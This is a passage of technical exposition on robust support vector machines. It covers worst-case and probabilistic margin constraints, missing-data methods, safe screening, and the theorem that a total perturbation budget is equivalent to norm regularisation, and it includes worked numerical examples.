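This is an SOCP whose size depends on the number of features, not the number of examples. The best κ is 1 divided by the minimum, and the worst-case error for each class is 1/(1 + κ²). Geometrically, two ellipsoids grow around the class means at the same rate until they touch, and the boundary is the hyperplane tangent to both at the point of contact.

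Suppose a single marker has mean 6 and standard deviation 2 in ill patients, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in healthy ones. Then κ = 6/(2 + 1) = 2, and the boundary is at 2, two standard deviations from each mean. The worst-case error is 20%. A boundary halfway between the means, at 3, would be only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of the ill patients, and up to 31% of them could be on the wrong side.

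If both classes are Gaussian, the boundary at 2 misclassifies only 2.3% of each class. The Gaussian assumption changes the error estimate but not the boundary, because the error decreases as κ grows under either formula. In *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines*, Maldonado, López and colleagues argue that the worst case may not suit data that are close to Gaussian, and develop Gaussian versions of two variants of the machine.

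Lanckriet and colleagues report that their method takes about as much computation as an SVM, and that its kernel version is competitive with existing methods, including SVMs. The method also always provides an explicit bound on the error. However, it estimates the means and covariances from all the examples, including examples far from the boundary. A distant group of very ill patients increases the variance of their class and can move the boundary, whereas an SVM ignores such patients once their margins are large enough.

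The bound is valid only if the means and covariances are correct, but in practice they are estimates. Lanckriet and colleagues allow for errors in them by modifying the input data. For a covariance matrix, if the Frobenius norm of the error (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most δ, the worst case adds δ to every diagonal entry.

Kim and colleagues tested this kind of protection on Fisher's linear discriminant, a related classifier that chooses the projection with the largest ratio of the squared difference between the projected means to the sum of the two projected variances. They used the Sonar data (208 examples, 60 features) and the Ionosphere data (351 examples, 34 features), with 100 random splits for each training-set size. The robust version was substantially more accurate when the training set was small, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew.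 This is what one would expect if estimation error is the problem, because a covariance matrix for 60 features has 1,830 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from a few dozen examples.

Nath, Bhattacharyya and Murty (2006) use an intermediate number of ellipsoids in *Clustering based large margin classification*. They group the examples into clusters, assume each cluster is spherical, and write one Chebyshev constraint per cluster. A million examples in 1,000 clusters would need 1,000 margin constraints.

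### Missing and uncertain data

Replacing a missing value with an interval from the same feature and class ignores the patient's other measurements. Bhattacharyya and his co-authors use those measurements to estimate both the missing value and its uncertainty. They assume that the features of each class are jointly Gaussian, and estimate the mean μ and covariance S with the EM algorithm, which alternates between filling the gaps and re-estimating μ and S. If a marks the available features of an example and m the missing ones, the formulas are

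- estimated value: μ_m + S_ma S_aa⁻¹ (x_a − μ_a)
- covariance of its error: S_mm − S_ma S_aa⁻¹ S_am

Ordinary imputation uses the estimate of the missing features but discards its covariance. The robust program puts that covariance in the entries of S_i for the missing features and sets the other entries to zero. Examples with no missing features therefore keep their ordinary linear constraints.

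Suppose that both markers have mean 2 and variance 1 among ill patients, with a covariance of 0.8. An ill patient has a value of 3 for marker A and no value for marker B. The estimate for B is 2 + 0.8 × (3 − 2) = 2.8, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. At η = 90%, the margin falls by 0.77|w_B| with the Gaussian multiplier and by 1.8|w_B| with the Chebyshev multiplier. If the markers were uncorrelated, the estimate would be 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the margin would fall by 1.28|w_B| and 3|w_B| respectively.

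A new patient's class is unknown, so the classifier fills in the missing values twice, once as if the patient were ill and once as if healthy. It divides each version's score by that score's standard deviation and uses the result with the larger absolute value. If the first result is 1.5 and the second is −0.4, it classifies the patient as ill.

The 2004 experiments used three public data sets: Pima (768 examples, 8 features), Heart (270, 13) and Ionosphere. The researchers deleted half of the features from either 50% or 90% of the examples, trained on nine tenths of the data, and averaged the results over ten random data sets. They mainly measured worst-case error, which counts an incomplete example as wrong whenever the boundary cuts its ellipsoid.

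By that measure, the robust classifier was marginally better than imputation when 50% of the examples were incomplete, and clearly better when 90% were. This is weak evidence of better predictions, since the robust program is designed to keep ellipsoids on the right side. It is more reassuring that the ordinary error did not get worse as η increased from 50%, the value at which the method is plain imputation.

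In their 2006 experiments, Shivaswamy and colleagues measured the ordinary error, the worst-case error, and an intermediate quantity, the share of the ellipsoid's volume on the wrong side of the boundary. In one experiment, on telling handwritten 3s from 8s, they deleted 75% of the pixels from half of the training images and from every test image. Over ten repetitions, the robust classifier did better than imputation on all three measures.

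They also deleted half of the feature values from 50% or 90% of the training examples in Heart, Ionosphere and Sonar, and from every test example. With a suitable multiplier, the robust classifier's error came very close to that of an ordinary SVM trained and tested on the complete data. That comparison favours the robust method somewhat, because the suitable multipliers are those at the best part of a curve of test errors, which a trainer could not see when choosing one. The test sets were also small. With ten test sets of about 27 patients each, as in Heart, the error rate can easily be off by two or three percentage points.

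The multipliers on these three data sets went up to about 1.4. For Gaussian errors this corresponds to η = 92%, but if only the mean and covariance are known, it guarantees only 66%. The improvements therefore came from ellipsoids far smaller than a distribution-free guarantee of 90% would require. The gaps in all these experiments were also random, so the results are weak evidence about medical records, where a missing test can itself be informative.

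Shivaswamy and colleagues extend the approach to regression with two second-order cone programs. One limits how much the prediction error can change when the features differ from their estimated values, and the other limits the prediction error itself. On 150 artificial observations and on the Boston housing data, both versions had lower robust error measures than ordinary support vector regression on imputed data.

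### Perturbations that help the classifier

Bi and Zhang, in *Support Vector Classification with Input Data Uncertainty*, let the perturbations help the classifier because they want to recover the one that clean data would have produced. They treat the true position of each example as an unknown parameter and estimate it along with the classifier. This approximates a maximum-likelihood estimate and resembles total least squares, a regression method for data with noisy inputs. The margin constraint becomes

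y_i(w·x_i + b) + ρ_i‖w‖₂ ≥ 1 − ξ_i

A very uncertain example therefore has little influence on the boundary, whereas under the worst-case constraint it needs a larger margin than the others.

In the probabilistic version, a plus sign corresponds to a negative κ. For Gaussian errors, κ = −1.28 gives η = 10%, so the example must satisfy its margin constraint with a probability of only 10%. The constraint is also no longer convex. Bi and Zhang alternate between training an ordinary SVM on the current positions and moving each example by ρ_i in the direction of its own class's side of the boundary. Shivaswamy and colleagues note that this procedure converges only to a local optimum.

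Bi and Zhang compared their method with the ordinary SVM on two artificial problems with two features and on handwritten digits, where the task was to separate odd from even numbers. They added Gaussian noise to the artificial training data, with extra noise for some examples near the boundary, and tested on 10,000 clean examples. They simulated uncertainty in the digits by rotating the images by up to 8 degrees. The error rates are averages over 50 trials:

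| Problem | Training examples | Ordinary SVM | Bi and Zhang's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear boundary | 20 | 8.9% | 6.1% |
| Linear boundary | 150 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Circular boundary | 20 | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| Circular boundary | 150 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Odd and even digits | 100 | 24.35% | 23.00% |
| Odd and even digits | 500 | 18.91% | 16.10% |

The results on artificial data support the method for its intended purpose, learning from noisy examples to classify clean ones. The digit results are harder to interpret because the improvement may only reflect a better choice of penalty. For linear classifiers, Bi and Zhang make the problem convex by replacing ‖w‖₂ in the margin constraint with a constant γ and requiring ‖w‖₂ ≤ γ. Every example in the digit experiment had the same radius ρ, so this change lowers the required margin from 1 to 1 − γρ for all of them. Dividing w, b and the slacks by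 1 − γρ then gives an ordinary SVM with a looser limit on ‖w‖₂. An ordinary SVM with a different C could therefore have produced the same classifier.

The better treatment of noise depends on the inputs the classifier will face. If they will be clean, there is little reason to protect against errors in them, and Bi and Zhang's approach makes sense. If they will be as noisy as the training data, or if someone will manipulate them, a classifier that relies on favourable errors will be too optimistic. Bhattacharyya and his co-authors called a comparison of the two approaches an important direction for research. In a doctoral thesis, Yang later developed an SOCP for spherical uncertainty that has a unique solution and a geometric interpretation similar to Bi and Zhang's.

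### The dual for spherical sets

When every ellipsoid is a sphere of radius ρ_i, the SOCP has a simple dual, which Nguyen and colleagues derive for the version without a bias. Choose a multiplier α_i between 0 and C for each example, and let v = Σ_i α_i y_i x_i and R = Σ_i α_i ρ_i. Since Cξ_i is at least α_i ξ_i, and ξ_i is at least 1 − y_i w·x_i + ρ_i‖w‖₂, the objective for any w is at least

Σ_i α_i + ½‖w‖₂² − w·v + R‖w‖₂

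This expression is smallest when w points in the direction of v and has length max(0, ‖v‖₂ − R). Substituting that w gives a lower bound on the objective, and the dual problem is to find the best such bound:

maximise Σ_i α_i − ½ max(0, ‖v‖₂ − R)² subject to 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C for every example i

A bias would add the constraint Σ_i α_i y_i = 0. The optimal weights are w = (1 − R/‖v‖₂)v if ‖v‖₂ exceeds R, and w = 0 otherwise. With interval data and the same L2 penalty, uncertainty reduced each weight separately and could set some to zero. Spherical uncertainty shortens the whole vector v by R without changing its direction, so it does not make the classifier sparse.

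For the two points (2, 1) and (−2, −1) with ρ = 1, both multipliers are 0.327 at the optimum, provided C ≥ 0.327. Then ‖v‖₂ = 1.46 and R = 0.65, so w has length 0.81, the same as in the direct calculation for L2-bounded perturbations.

### Dropping examples safely

An example whose whole ball lies beyond the line where the margin is 1 has α_i = 0, and removing it does not change the solution. But this line depends on the optimal weights w*, which are unknown until the problem is solved. Nguyen and colleagues use the dual to bound the region containing w*.

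Suppose the solver has stopped early, with weights w and multipliers α. The primal objective at w is at least the optimal value, and the dual objective at α is at most the optimal value. Their difference G, the duality gap, therefore limits how far the objective at w is above its minimum. The term ½‖w‖₂² makes the objective strongly convex, so it rises by at least ½‖w − w*‖₂² between w* and w. It follows that

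‖w − w*‖₂ ≤ r, where r = √(2G)

Within this distance, the score of example i can change by at most r‖x_i‖₂, and the length of the weight vector by at most r. At the optimum, the margin left after the worst perturbation is therefore at least

y_i w·x_i − r‖x_i‖₂ − ρ_i(‖w‖₂ + r)

If this lower bound on an example's worst-case margin exceeds 1, the example can be left out of training. A matching upper bound identifies examples whose worst-case margin is certainly below 1. Their multipliers must equal C, but they still affect the boundary, so the final training run has to include them.

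To illustrate the rule, we add a third example at (6, 3) in the positive class to the two points above, with ρ = 1 for all three and C = 1. If the solver stops at α = (0.3, 0.3, 0), the primal objective is 0.442 and the dual objective is 0.325. The gap is 0.117, so r = 0.48. The lower bound for the third example is 0.51, and the rule cannot remove it. At α = (0.32, 0.32, 0), the gap is 0.030 and r = 0.25. The lower bound rises to 2.62, so the rule can remove the example before the solver reaches the optimum.

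The procedure alternates between solving the remaining problem roughly and applying the rule again, because a smaller gap removes more examples.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on Breast Cancer Wisconsin (569 examples, 30 features) and Spambase (4,601 emails, 57 features). They used four values of C from 0.01 to 10 and four values of ρ from 0 to 0.05, and repeated each combination 100 times. Screening made training 1.07 to 18.96 times faster on the first data set and 1.54 to 9.85 times faster on the second. It screened 96.5% to 98.9% of the examples in the first and 89.3% to 99.8% in the second. (The paper's results section calls them features, but the rule screens examples.)

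The rule cannot remove anything until the solver has made some progress on the full data set, which helps explain why the speed-ups vary so widely. The speed-ups also depend on the baseline solver. Nguyen and colleagues solved the SOCP with SCS, a general-purpose solver, through the modelling package CVXPY, because Python has no dedicated library for robust SVMs comparable to those for ordinary ones. A specialised solver would probably be faster, so the gain from screening could be smaller. Both data sets are small enough for ordinary software, so the benefit of screening remains untested on millions of examples, where training time matters most.

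## Why a total perturbation budget equals norm regularisation

So far each example has had its own perturbation budget, which puts the dual norm of w inside every hinge loss. Any penalty on w, such as λt in the linear program for L1-bounded perturbations, was chosen separately. If all the examples share one total budget, the dual norm appears outside the hinge losses as the penalty, and the robust problem becomes the ordinary norm-regularised SVM.

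### The theorem

Suppose that no hyperplane classifies the training data without error, and that the adversary may choose any perturbations with ‖δ_1‖ + … + ‖δ_n‖ ≤ c. Xu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2009, proved that the following two problems are equivalent:

minimise over w, b the maximum over δ of Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·(x_i + δ_i) + b))

minimise over w, b c‖w‖_dual + Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i)

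The two objectives are equal for every w and b, not just at the minimum, so adding the same function of w and b to both keeps them equal.

The first problem has no penalty term on w. Large weights are discouraged only because they let the adversary increase the loss more per unit of budget. The bias b is not penalised, as in the standard SVM, because the adversary changes only the features.

### The proof

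Fix w and b, and let a_i = ‖δ_i‖ be the share of the budget that the adversary spends on example i.

For the upper bound, giving example i a share a_i of the budget lowers its margin by at most a_i‖w‖_dual. The hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls, so the example's loss rises by at most this amount. The shares add up to at most c, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖_dual.

The lower bound holds because the data are not separable, so at least one example t has m_t ≤ 0. Its hinge loss is 1 − m_t, which rises by one unit for every unit that the margin falls. If the adversary uses the whole budget to move this example in the worst direction, its margin falls by c‖w‖_dual and its loss rises by the same amount. The worst-case total loss therefore rises by at least c‖w‖_dual. Together with the upper bound, this proves the theorem.

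Only the lower bound uses the assumption that the data are not separable. Any example with a margin of at most 1 would work in place of a misclassified one, but on separable data a classifier may have no such example.

The upper bound also limits the loss on future messages. Suppose that each future message is a copy of a training message with the same label, and that the features have moved by at most c in total across all messages. Then the total hinge loss on the future messages is at most the training loss plus c‖w‖_dual. Xu and colleagues point out that this bound doesn't depend on how rich the class of classifiers is, or require the messages to be sampled independently from one distribution. If 1,000 messages each move by 0.1, the total is 100, and with ‖w‖_dual = 5 the loss rises by at most 500, or 0.5 per message. The bound is loose when future messages differ greatly from the training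 messages they are paired with, as a new kind of spam may.

### Three points on a line

Take one feature, with positive examples at 2 and −3 and a negative example at −2. No threshold separates the classes, because the negative example lies between the two positive ones. Let w = 0.5, b = 0 and c = 1:

| Position | Class | Margin | Hinge loss | Hinge loss after this example moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
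| 2 | + | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −2 | − | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −3 | + | −1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The hinge losses sum to 2.5. The penalty c|w| is 0.5, so the worst case should be 3.0. The adversary can reach it by moving the misclassified example from −3 to −4, but moving 2 to 1 or −2 to −1 adds the same 0.5. So does splitting the budget equally between the first and third examples, which adds 0.25 to each loss. (If each example had a budget of 1 to itself, the worst case would be 4.0.)

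With w = 0.6, it matters more which example the adversary moves. The margins are now 1.2, 1.2 and −1.8, and the hinge losses sum to 2.8. Moving the misclassified example by 1 adds 0.6 to this sum, as the theorem states. Moving either of the others by 1 adds only 0.4, because the first 0.2 of the fall in its margin leaves its hinge loss at zero.

Setting w = 0 and b = 1 does better than both of these classifiers on the three points. It gives a loss of 2, which the adversary cannot increase. The theorem holds for this classifier too, since the penalty is zero.

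### Aggregated uncertainty sets

In all these cases the adversary loses nothing by spending the whole budget on a single example, and this is true in general. For given shares, the worst total loss is

Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i + a_i‖w‖_dual)

which is a convex function of the shares. The shares must be non-negative and sum to at most c. A convex function on such a set reaches its maximum at a corner, and at each corner the adversary spends either nothing or everything on one example. The argument does not require the data to be inseparable.

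It follows that a limit on how the adversary spreads the budget makes no difference, as long as the adversary can still spend all of it on any one example. Xu and colleagues use this freedom to define a whole family of uncertainty sets with the same worst case. They begin with a set N₀ of perturbations for one example. N₀ is an atomic uncertainty set if

- it contains the zero perturbation, and
- for every w, the largest value of w·δ over N₀ is finite and equals the largest value of −w·δ.

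From N₀ they build two sets of joint perturbations:

- N⁻, in which one example moves by any δ in N₀ and all the others stay where they are
- N⁺, in which example i moves by a_iδ_i, where each δ_i is in N₀ and the a_i are non-negative and sum to 1

A sublinear aggregated uncertainty set is any set that contains N⁻ and lies within N⁺. Xu and colleagues give three examples, in all of which N₀ is the ball of radius c:

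1. Σ_i ‖δ_i‖ ≤ c
2. ‖δ_t‖ ≤ c for one example t, and δ_i = 0 for all the others
3. Σ_i √(c‖δ_i‖) ≤ c

The first set is the total budget, which equals N⁺, and the second equals N⁻. The third allows less total movement when several examples move by equal amounts. One example alone can move by c, but two can move by only c/4 each, and ten by only c/100 each. With two examples and one feature, we can plot δ_1 against δ_2. The total budget is a diamond, the second set is a cross, and the third is a four-pointed star with sides that curve inwards. All three reach the same four points on the axes, at distance c from the centre.

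The worst case is the same for the whole family because every member of N⁺ is a weighted average of members of N⁻. The total loss is convex in the perturbations, so its value at a weighted average of points cannot exceed its largest value at those points.

The general form of the theorem replaces the norm with the support function h of N₀. For inseparable data and any function r(w, b), the worst case of r(w, b) plus the total hinge loss is

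r(w, b) + h(w) + Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i)

The proof is the same, with h(w) in place of c‖w‖_dual. Because N₀ is symmetric, the penalty does not depend on the misclassified example's class.

If N₀ is an ellipsoid with matrix S and size κ, for instance, the penalty is κ√(w·Sw). The usual L2 penalty corresponds to a sphere, so it treats errors in all directions as equally likely to do harm. Xu and colleagues argue that trainers should choose the penalty to suit how their data vary. They suggest splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. The direction of the differences would indicate which norm to use, and their total size would help to set c. But two halves of a random sample differ even when every measurement is exact, so this method would count natural variation within a class as noise.

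### A penalty for each norm

The norm that measures each perturbation determines the penalty:

| Norm of each perturbation | Penalty | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | c‖w‖∞ | infinity-norm SVM |
| L2 | c‖w‖₂ | standard SVM, with a different constant |
| L∞ | c‖w‖₁ | 1-norm SVM |

Xu and colleagues state the theorem with the norms swapped, using the dual norm for the perturbations and the original norm for w. The two statements are equivalent because the dual of the dual norm is the original norm.

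The linear programs for L1-bounded and interval perturbations already contain a total budget. If every ρ_i is zero, the L1 program minimises λ‖w‖∞ plus the ordinary hinge loss, so λ is a total budget for perturbations measured in L1. If every half-width r_ij is zero, λ in the interval program is a total budget for perturbations measured in L∞.

Both kinds of budget can also apply at once. Suppose the adversary can move each example by up to ρ_i, and can then move the examples further by a total of λ, with the same norm for both. For inseparable data, the proof above gives a worst case of

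Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i + ρ_i‖w‖_dual) + λ‖w‖_dual

This is the objective of the full program. A trainer could use ρ_i for the known tolerance of each measurement and λ for a few gross errors whose location is unknown.

The theorem also gives a robust interpretation of Liknon, a classifier for molecular profiles that minimises ‖w‖₁ plus C times the hinge loss. Its objective does not model measurement error, but when the data are inseparable, minimising it is equivalent to training against perturbations with a total L∞ size of at most 1/C. A few tissue samples with thousands of transcripts each are usually separable, so the theorem often does not cover such data.

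If the adversary has one total budget λ in L∞ and another, μ, in L2, the two penalties add to give λ‖w‖₁ + μ‖w‖₂. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, derive the same sum for least squares, where it is a form of the elastic net. Their adversary applies two perturbations to the data at once, one with a limit for each feature and the other with a limit for the data as a whole.

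The effect of c depends on the number of examples, n. Dividing the objective by n gives (c/n)‖w‖_dual plus the average hinge loss. With ten times as many examples and the same c, the classifier allows for a tenth of the average movement per example. To keep that average constant, c must grow in proportion to n.

### Squared and unsquared penalties

With the L2 norm, the theorem gives the penalty c‖w‖₂, whereas the standard SVM minimises ½‖w‖₂² + CH, where H is the total hinge loss. The two forms still produce the same nonzero classifiers.

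Let r be the length of w. Dividing the standard objective by C gives the penalty r²/(2C), which rises at the rate r/C. The plain penalty cr rises at the constant rate c. At a minimum, the penalty must rise as fast as the hinge loss falls. When c = r/C, the two penalties rise at the same rate, so a w that meets this condition for one objective also meets it for the other. The condition guarantees a minimum only for convex functions, and Xu and colleagues use the convexity of the norm and the hinge loss to justify the change of constant.

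In one direction, a short calculation proves the claim without calculus. Suppose that w and b minimise c‖w‖₂ + H, that r = ‖w‖₂ is positive, and that C = r/c. Let w′ and b′ be any other classifier, with length r′ and hinge loss H′. Since (r′ − r)² cannot be negative, ½r′² is at least rr′ − ½r². Therefore

½r′² + CH′ ≥ C(cr′ + H′) − ½r² ≥ C(cr + H) − ½r² = ½r² + CH

The first step uses Cc = r, and the second uses the assumption that w and b are optimal for the plain penalty. So w and b also minimise the standard objective.

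The total budget c that corresponds to a given C depends on the length of the solution w, so we can compute it only after training, as c = ‖w‖₂/C. For the toy filter, whose weights have length 5, C = 1 would correspond to a total budget of 5.

Nor is the relationship between c and C one-to-one. Take the three points again, but with three copies of the positive example at 2 and three copies of the negative example at −2, and still one positive example at −3. With the best b for each w, the total hinge loss is 6 − 7w for w between 0 and 0.5, and 2 + w for larger w. The standard SVM then gives:

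| C | w | Equivalent total budget c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 7 |

Under the plain penalty, the solution is w = 0.5 for any budget below 7 and w = 0 for any budget above 7. At exactly 7, every w from 0 to 0.5 is optimal. The standard SVM with positive C below 1/14 gives one of these solutions, w = 7C, so every such C corresponds to a budget of 7. No positive C corresponds to a budget above 7, because the squared penalty is nearly flat around zero and never makes w exactly zero on these data.

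At a budget of 7, the classifiers before and after the switch have the same worst-case loss. With w = 0.5 and b = 0, the hinge loss is 2.5, but the adversary can raise it to 6 by moving the outlier from −3 to −10. The classifier with w = 0 and b = 1 misclassifies three negative examples, which gives it a loss of 6, but the adversary cannot raise this loss because the classifier ignores the feature. For budgets above 7, this classifier therefore has the lower worst-case loss.

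### Earlier results for regression

According to Bertsimas and Copenhaver, the link between robustness and regularisation was first studied in regression, by El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*. El Ghaoui and Lebret minimised the worst-case residual when the data are unknown but bounded. They showed that this is a second-order cone program (SOCP) that takes about as much computation as one singular value decomposition. They interpreted the method as Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises the size of the coefficients, with the penalty parameter computed rigorously from the bound on the data.

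A simple version shows how the regression result compares with the one for SVMs. Let β be the coefficients and z the vector of residuals, one per example. The adversary adds a matrix Δ to the features, with one row per example, and the squares of all its entries sum to at most λ². The worst length of the residual vector is then

‖z‖₂ + λ‖β‖₂

Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove a more general statement in two steps, as in the SVM proof. The triangle inequality gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, the adversary moves every example along β by an amount proportional to its residual.

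Suppose there are two residuals, 3 and 4, with λ = 1 and ‖β‖₂ = 1. The residual vector has length 5. If the adversary moves the examples by 0.6 and 0.8, the residuals become 3.6 and 4.8, and the length becomes 6. Using the whole budget on the second example gives residuals of 3 and 5, and a length of 5.83. To do the most damage in least squares, the adversary must therefore spread the budget in proportion to the residuals, whereas the adversary of an SVM can always concentrate it on one example.

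Regression also needs no condition like inseparability, because the absolute residual can always grow at the full rate in at least one direction, even from zero. The hinge loss, by contrast, is flat for margins above 1, so perturbing an example there may have no effect.

Here too, the robust problem uses unsquared norms, while ridge regression minimises the squared length of the residual vector plus a multiple of ‖β‖₂². Bertsimas and Copenhaver follow the usual convention of treating the two as equivalent, and note that an exact result for the squared loss requires more complicated uncertainty sets.

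The lasso is a regression method that penalises ‖β‖₁, which sets many coefficients to zero. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) derived it by assuming an adversary who perturbs each feature separately. Each column of the perturbation matrix Δ contains the changes to one feature across all examples and may have an L2 norm of up to λ. The largest possible L2 norm of the residual vector is then ‖z‖₂ + λ‖β‖₁, where z is the residual vector without perturbation.

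A similar set works for the SVM. Suppose that for each feature, the absolute changes across all examples sum to at most c. The margins then fall by at most cΣ_j|w_j| in total, and the adversary can achieve this by changing every feature of one misclassified example by c. The penalty is c‖w‖₁, the same as for a total budget in L∞. This set is larger than N⁺ because it allows the adversary to change one feature of the first example by c and a different feature of the second example by c, which would need a total budget of 2c. The family Xu and colleagues defined is therefore sufficient for the equivalence, but not necessary.

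In regression, the equivalence fails when the loss and the uncertainty set do not match. If every entry of the data matrix can change by up to λ and the loss is the L2 length of the residual vector, Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the worst case lies between

‖z‖₂ + λ‖β‖₁ and ‖z‖₂ + √n·λ‖β‖₁

The worst case is close to the lower limit when one residual is much larger than the rest, and it equals the upper limit when all residuals are the same size. With 10,000 examples, the two penalties differ by a factor of 100. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also show that the robust and regularised problems may share no solution when the equivalence fails, whatever the size of the penalty.

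If the loss is instead the sum of the absolute residuals, the same uncertainty set gives exactly the penalty nλ‖β‖₁, because the worst-case perturbation of each example adds λ‖β‖₁ to the loss, regardless of its residual. The hinge loss is also a sum over examples, but only examples with margins of at most 1 add the full norm term.

### From regression to classification

The theorem for SVMs came about a decade after the first result for least squares, although robust classifiers already existed. Xu and colleagues explain that earlier work took classifiers that already had a penalty and protected them against perturbations. This added a term to each margin constraint, and nobody was trying to connect that term with the penalty in the objective. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) also describes this connection as what was new in the theorem. The closest precursor, published by Bhattacharyya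 in 2004, related per-example sets to the regularised SVM. According to Xu and colleagues, its meaning was unclear because it used a non-standard loss that is not an upper bound on the number of misclassified examples.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Apostolos Fertis independently found the equivalence for linear classifiers in 2008, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Fertis describes the two discoveries as simultaneous in his doctoral thesis, *A robust optimization approach to statistical estimation problems*, which Bertsimas supervised at MIT. The thesis also shows that uncertainty sets of several sizes and structures each lead to a regularisation problem.

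Xu and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation of why regularised classifiers tend to be robust. For bounded changes to the features, the explanation is complete, because the penalty equals the largest increase in training loss that the adversary can cause. The theorem alone does not show that this robustness is why regularised classifiers predict well on new data. Xu and colleagues address that question with a separate proof of consistency.

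*On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2014) extends the equivalence to structured prediction, where the output is a set of related labels. For example, a model might label every page of a website at once, when linked pages tend to have the same label. A structural SVM scores each possible labelling, and its loss depends on how far the correct labelling outscores the wrong ones.

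Torkamani and Lowd consider perturbations in the space of the features that determine these scores. For ellipsoidal sets of perturbations, robust training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty based on the dual norm, as for the binary SVM. For polyhedral sets, the penalty is linear in a transformed version of the weights, and the transformation depends on the inequalities that define the polyhedron. The two kinds of set can be combined. In their experiments on real data, the robust version outperformed the ordinary structural SVM when the test data had drifted from the training data.

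In one chapter of the thesis *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Torkamani (2016) trains a classifier for linked objects directly against an adversary who alters the objects' features. Many of the classifier's weights end up at the same maximum size, and Torkamani suggests that an L∞ penalty might achieve the same robustness. This fits the theorem well, since a total budget on perturbations measured in L1 gives an L∞ penalty. However, the theorem does not strictly apply here because the classifier solves a different problem from the binary SVM.

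## Where the equivalence fails

The theorem assumes that the data are not separable and that all examples share one budget. On separable data, the penalty c‖w‖_dual can exceed the harm the adversary can do. If each example has its own budget, the dual norm stays inside the hinge losses, so the objective is no longer the hinge loss plus a fixed penalty. Per-example budgets can still lead to the same boundary as a norm penalty.

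### Separable data

Fix w and b, with w nonzero, and let m_min be the smallest functional margin. Under a total budget c, the adversary does most harm by spending everything on an example with this margin. If m_min ≤ 1, the loss rises by the full c‖w‖_dual, so the worst case equals the hinge loss plus the penalty, whether or not the data are separable. If m_min > 1, the first part of the fall in the margin causes no loss. The worst-case total loss is then

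max(0, 1 − m_min + c‖w‖_dual)

while the regularised objective is c‖w‖_dual, which is larger.

Take a positive example at 2 and a negative one at −2, with b = 0 and c = 1. Both margins are 2w.

| w | Hinge loss | Worst-case loss | Hinge loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The two objectives are equal for w ≤ 0.5 and differ for larger w. The regularised objective has its minimum of 0.5 at w = 0.5. The worst-case loss is 0 for every w ≥ 1.

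If the trainer also chooses b, the two problems can give different boundaries. With w = 2 and b = 1, the boundary is at −0.5, and moving either example by 1 still leaves it a margin of at least 1. Any boundary strictly between −1 and 1 achieves zero worst-case loss if w is large enough, whereas the regularised SVM has only one solution, with the boundary at 0. On these data, solving the min-max problem alone does not guarantee the widest strip between the classes.

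Whether the solutions differ depends on the size of the budget c. Let γ be the largest possible distance between a separating hyperplane and its nearest example, measured in the norm of the perturbation. Here γ = 2. Since m_min is at most γ‖w‖_dual, zero worst-case loss is possible exactly when c < γ. Any regularised solution has an example with a margin of at most 1, because otherwise shrinking w and b would lower the penalty without causing loss. For 0 < c < γ, the two objectives are equal and positive at that solution, but the minimum of the robust objective is zero, so the two problems have no solution in common.

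For c > γ they have the same solutions. Suppose that every margin exceeds 1. Dividing w and b by m_min lowers the worst-case loss by

(m_min − 1)(c‖w‖_dual / m_min − 1)

which is positive because c‖w‖_dual > γ‖w‖_dual ≥ m_min. A classifier that minimises the worst-case loss must therefore have an example with a margin of at most 1, and for such classifiers the two objectives are equal. In the example with c = 3, both are smallest at w = 0.5, with a value of 1.5. So on separable data the equivalence fails only when the budget is too small to carry a single example across the best boundary. (At c = γ the minimum values agree, but the robust problem can have extra solutions.)

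Separable data are common when there are more features than examples. Xu and colleagues point out that some widely used kernels, such as the Gaussian, make every training set separable, and that the regularised objective is still an upper bound on the worst case when the data are separable. The guarantee it gives is valid but unnecessarily loose.

### A budget for every example

With a per-example budget ρ, the worst-case total loss is

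Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i + ρ‖w‖_dual)

The norm term adds the full ρ‖w‖_dual to the loss of an example with a margin of at most 1. It adds less if the margin is between 1 and 1 + ρ‖w‖_dual, and nothing if the margin is larger still. With n examples, the worst case is therefore at most

Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i) + nρ‖w‖_dual

and for nonzero w the two are equal only if every margin is at most 1.

The three points from the discussion of the theorem are a positive example at 2, a negative one at −2 and a positive one at −3. With ρ = 1, b = 0 and w = 0.5, their margins are 1, 1 and −1.5. The worst-case losses are 0.5, 0.5 and 3, which sum to 4, and the bound is also 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. At w = 1 the margins are 2, 2 and −3. Only the misclassified example can now have a positive loss, so the worst case is 5, but the bound is 4 + 3 = 7.

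Xu and colleagues use this bound to argue against per-example sets. The smallest per-example set that contains every perturbation allowed by a total budget c has ρ = c. Its perturbations can add up to nc, which in the extreme case leads to a regularisation coefficient of nc. But if only 50 of 1,000 messages have margins below 1 + ρ‖w‖_dual, the norm term adds at most 50ρ‖w‖_dual to the loss. A trainer can also choose a smaller ρ. With ρ = c/n, the per-example set lies inside the total-budget set, so its adversary is weaker.

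### The same boundary with a different coefficient

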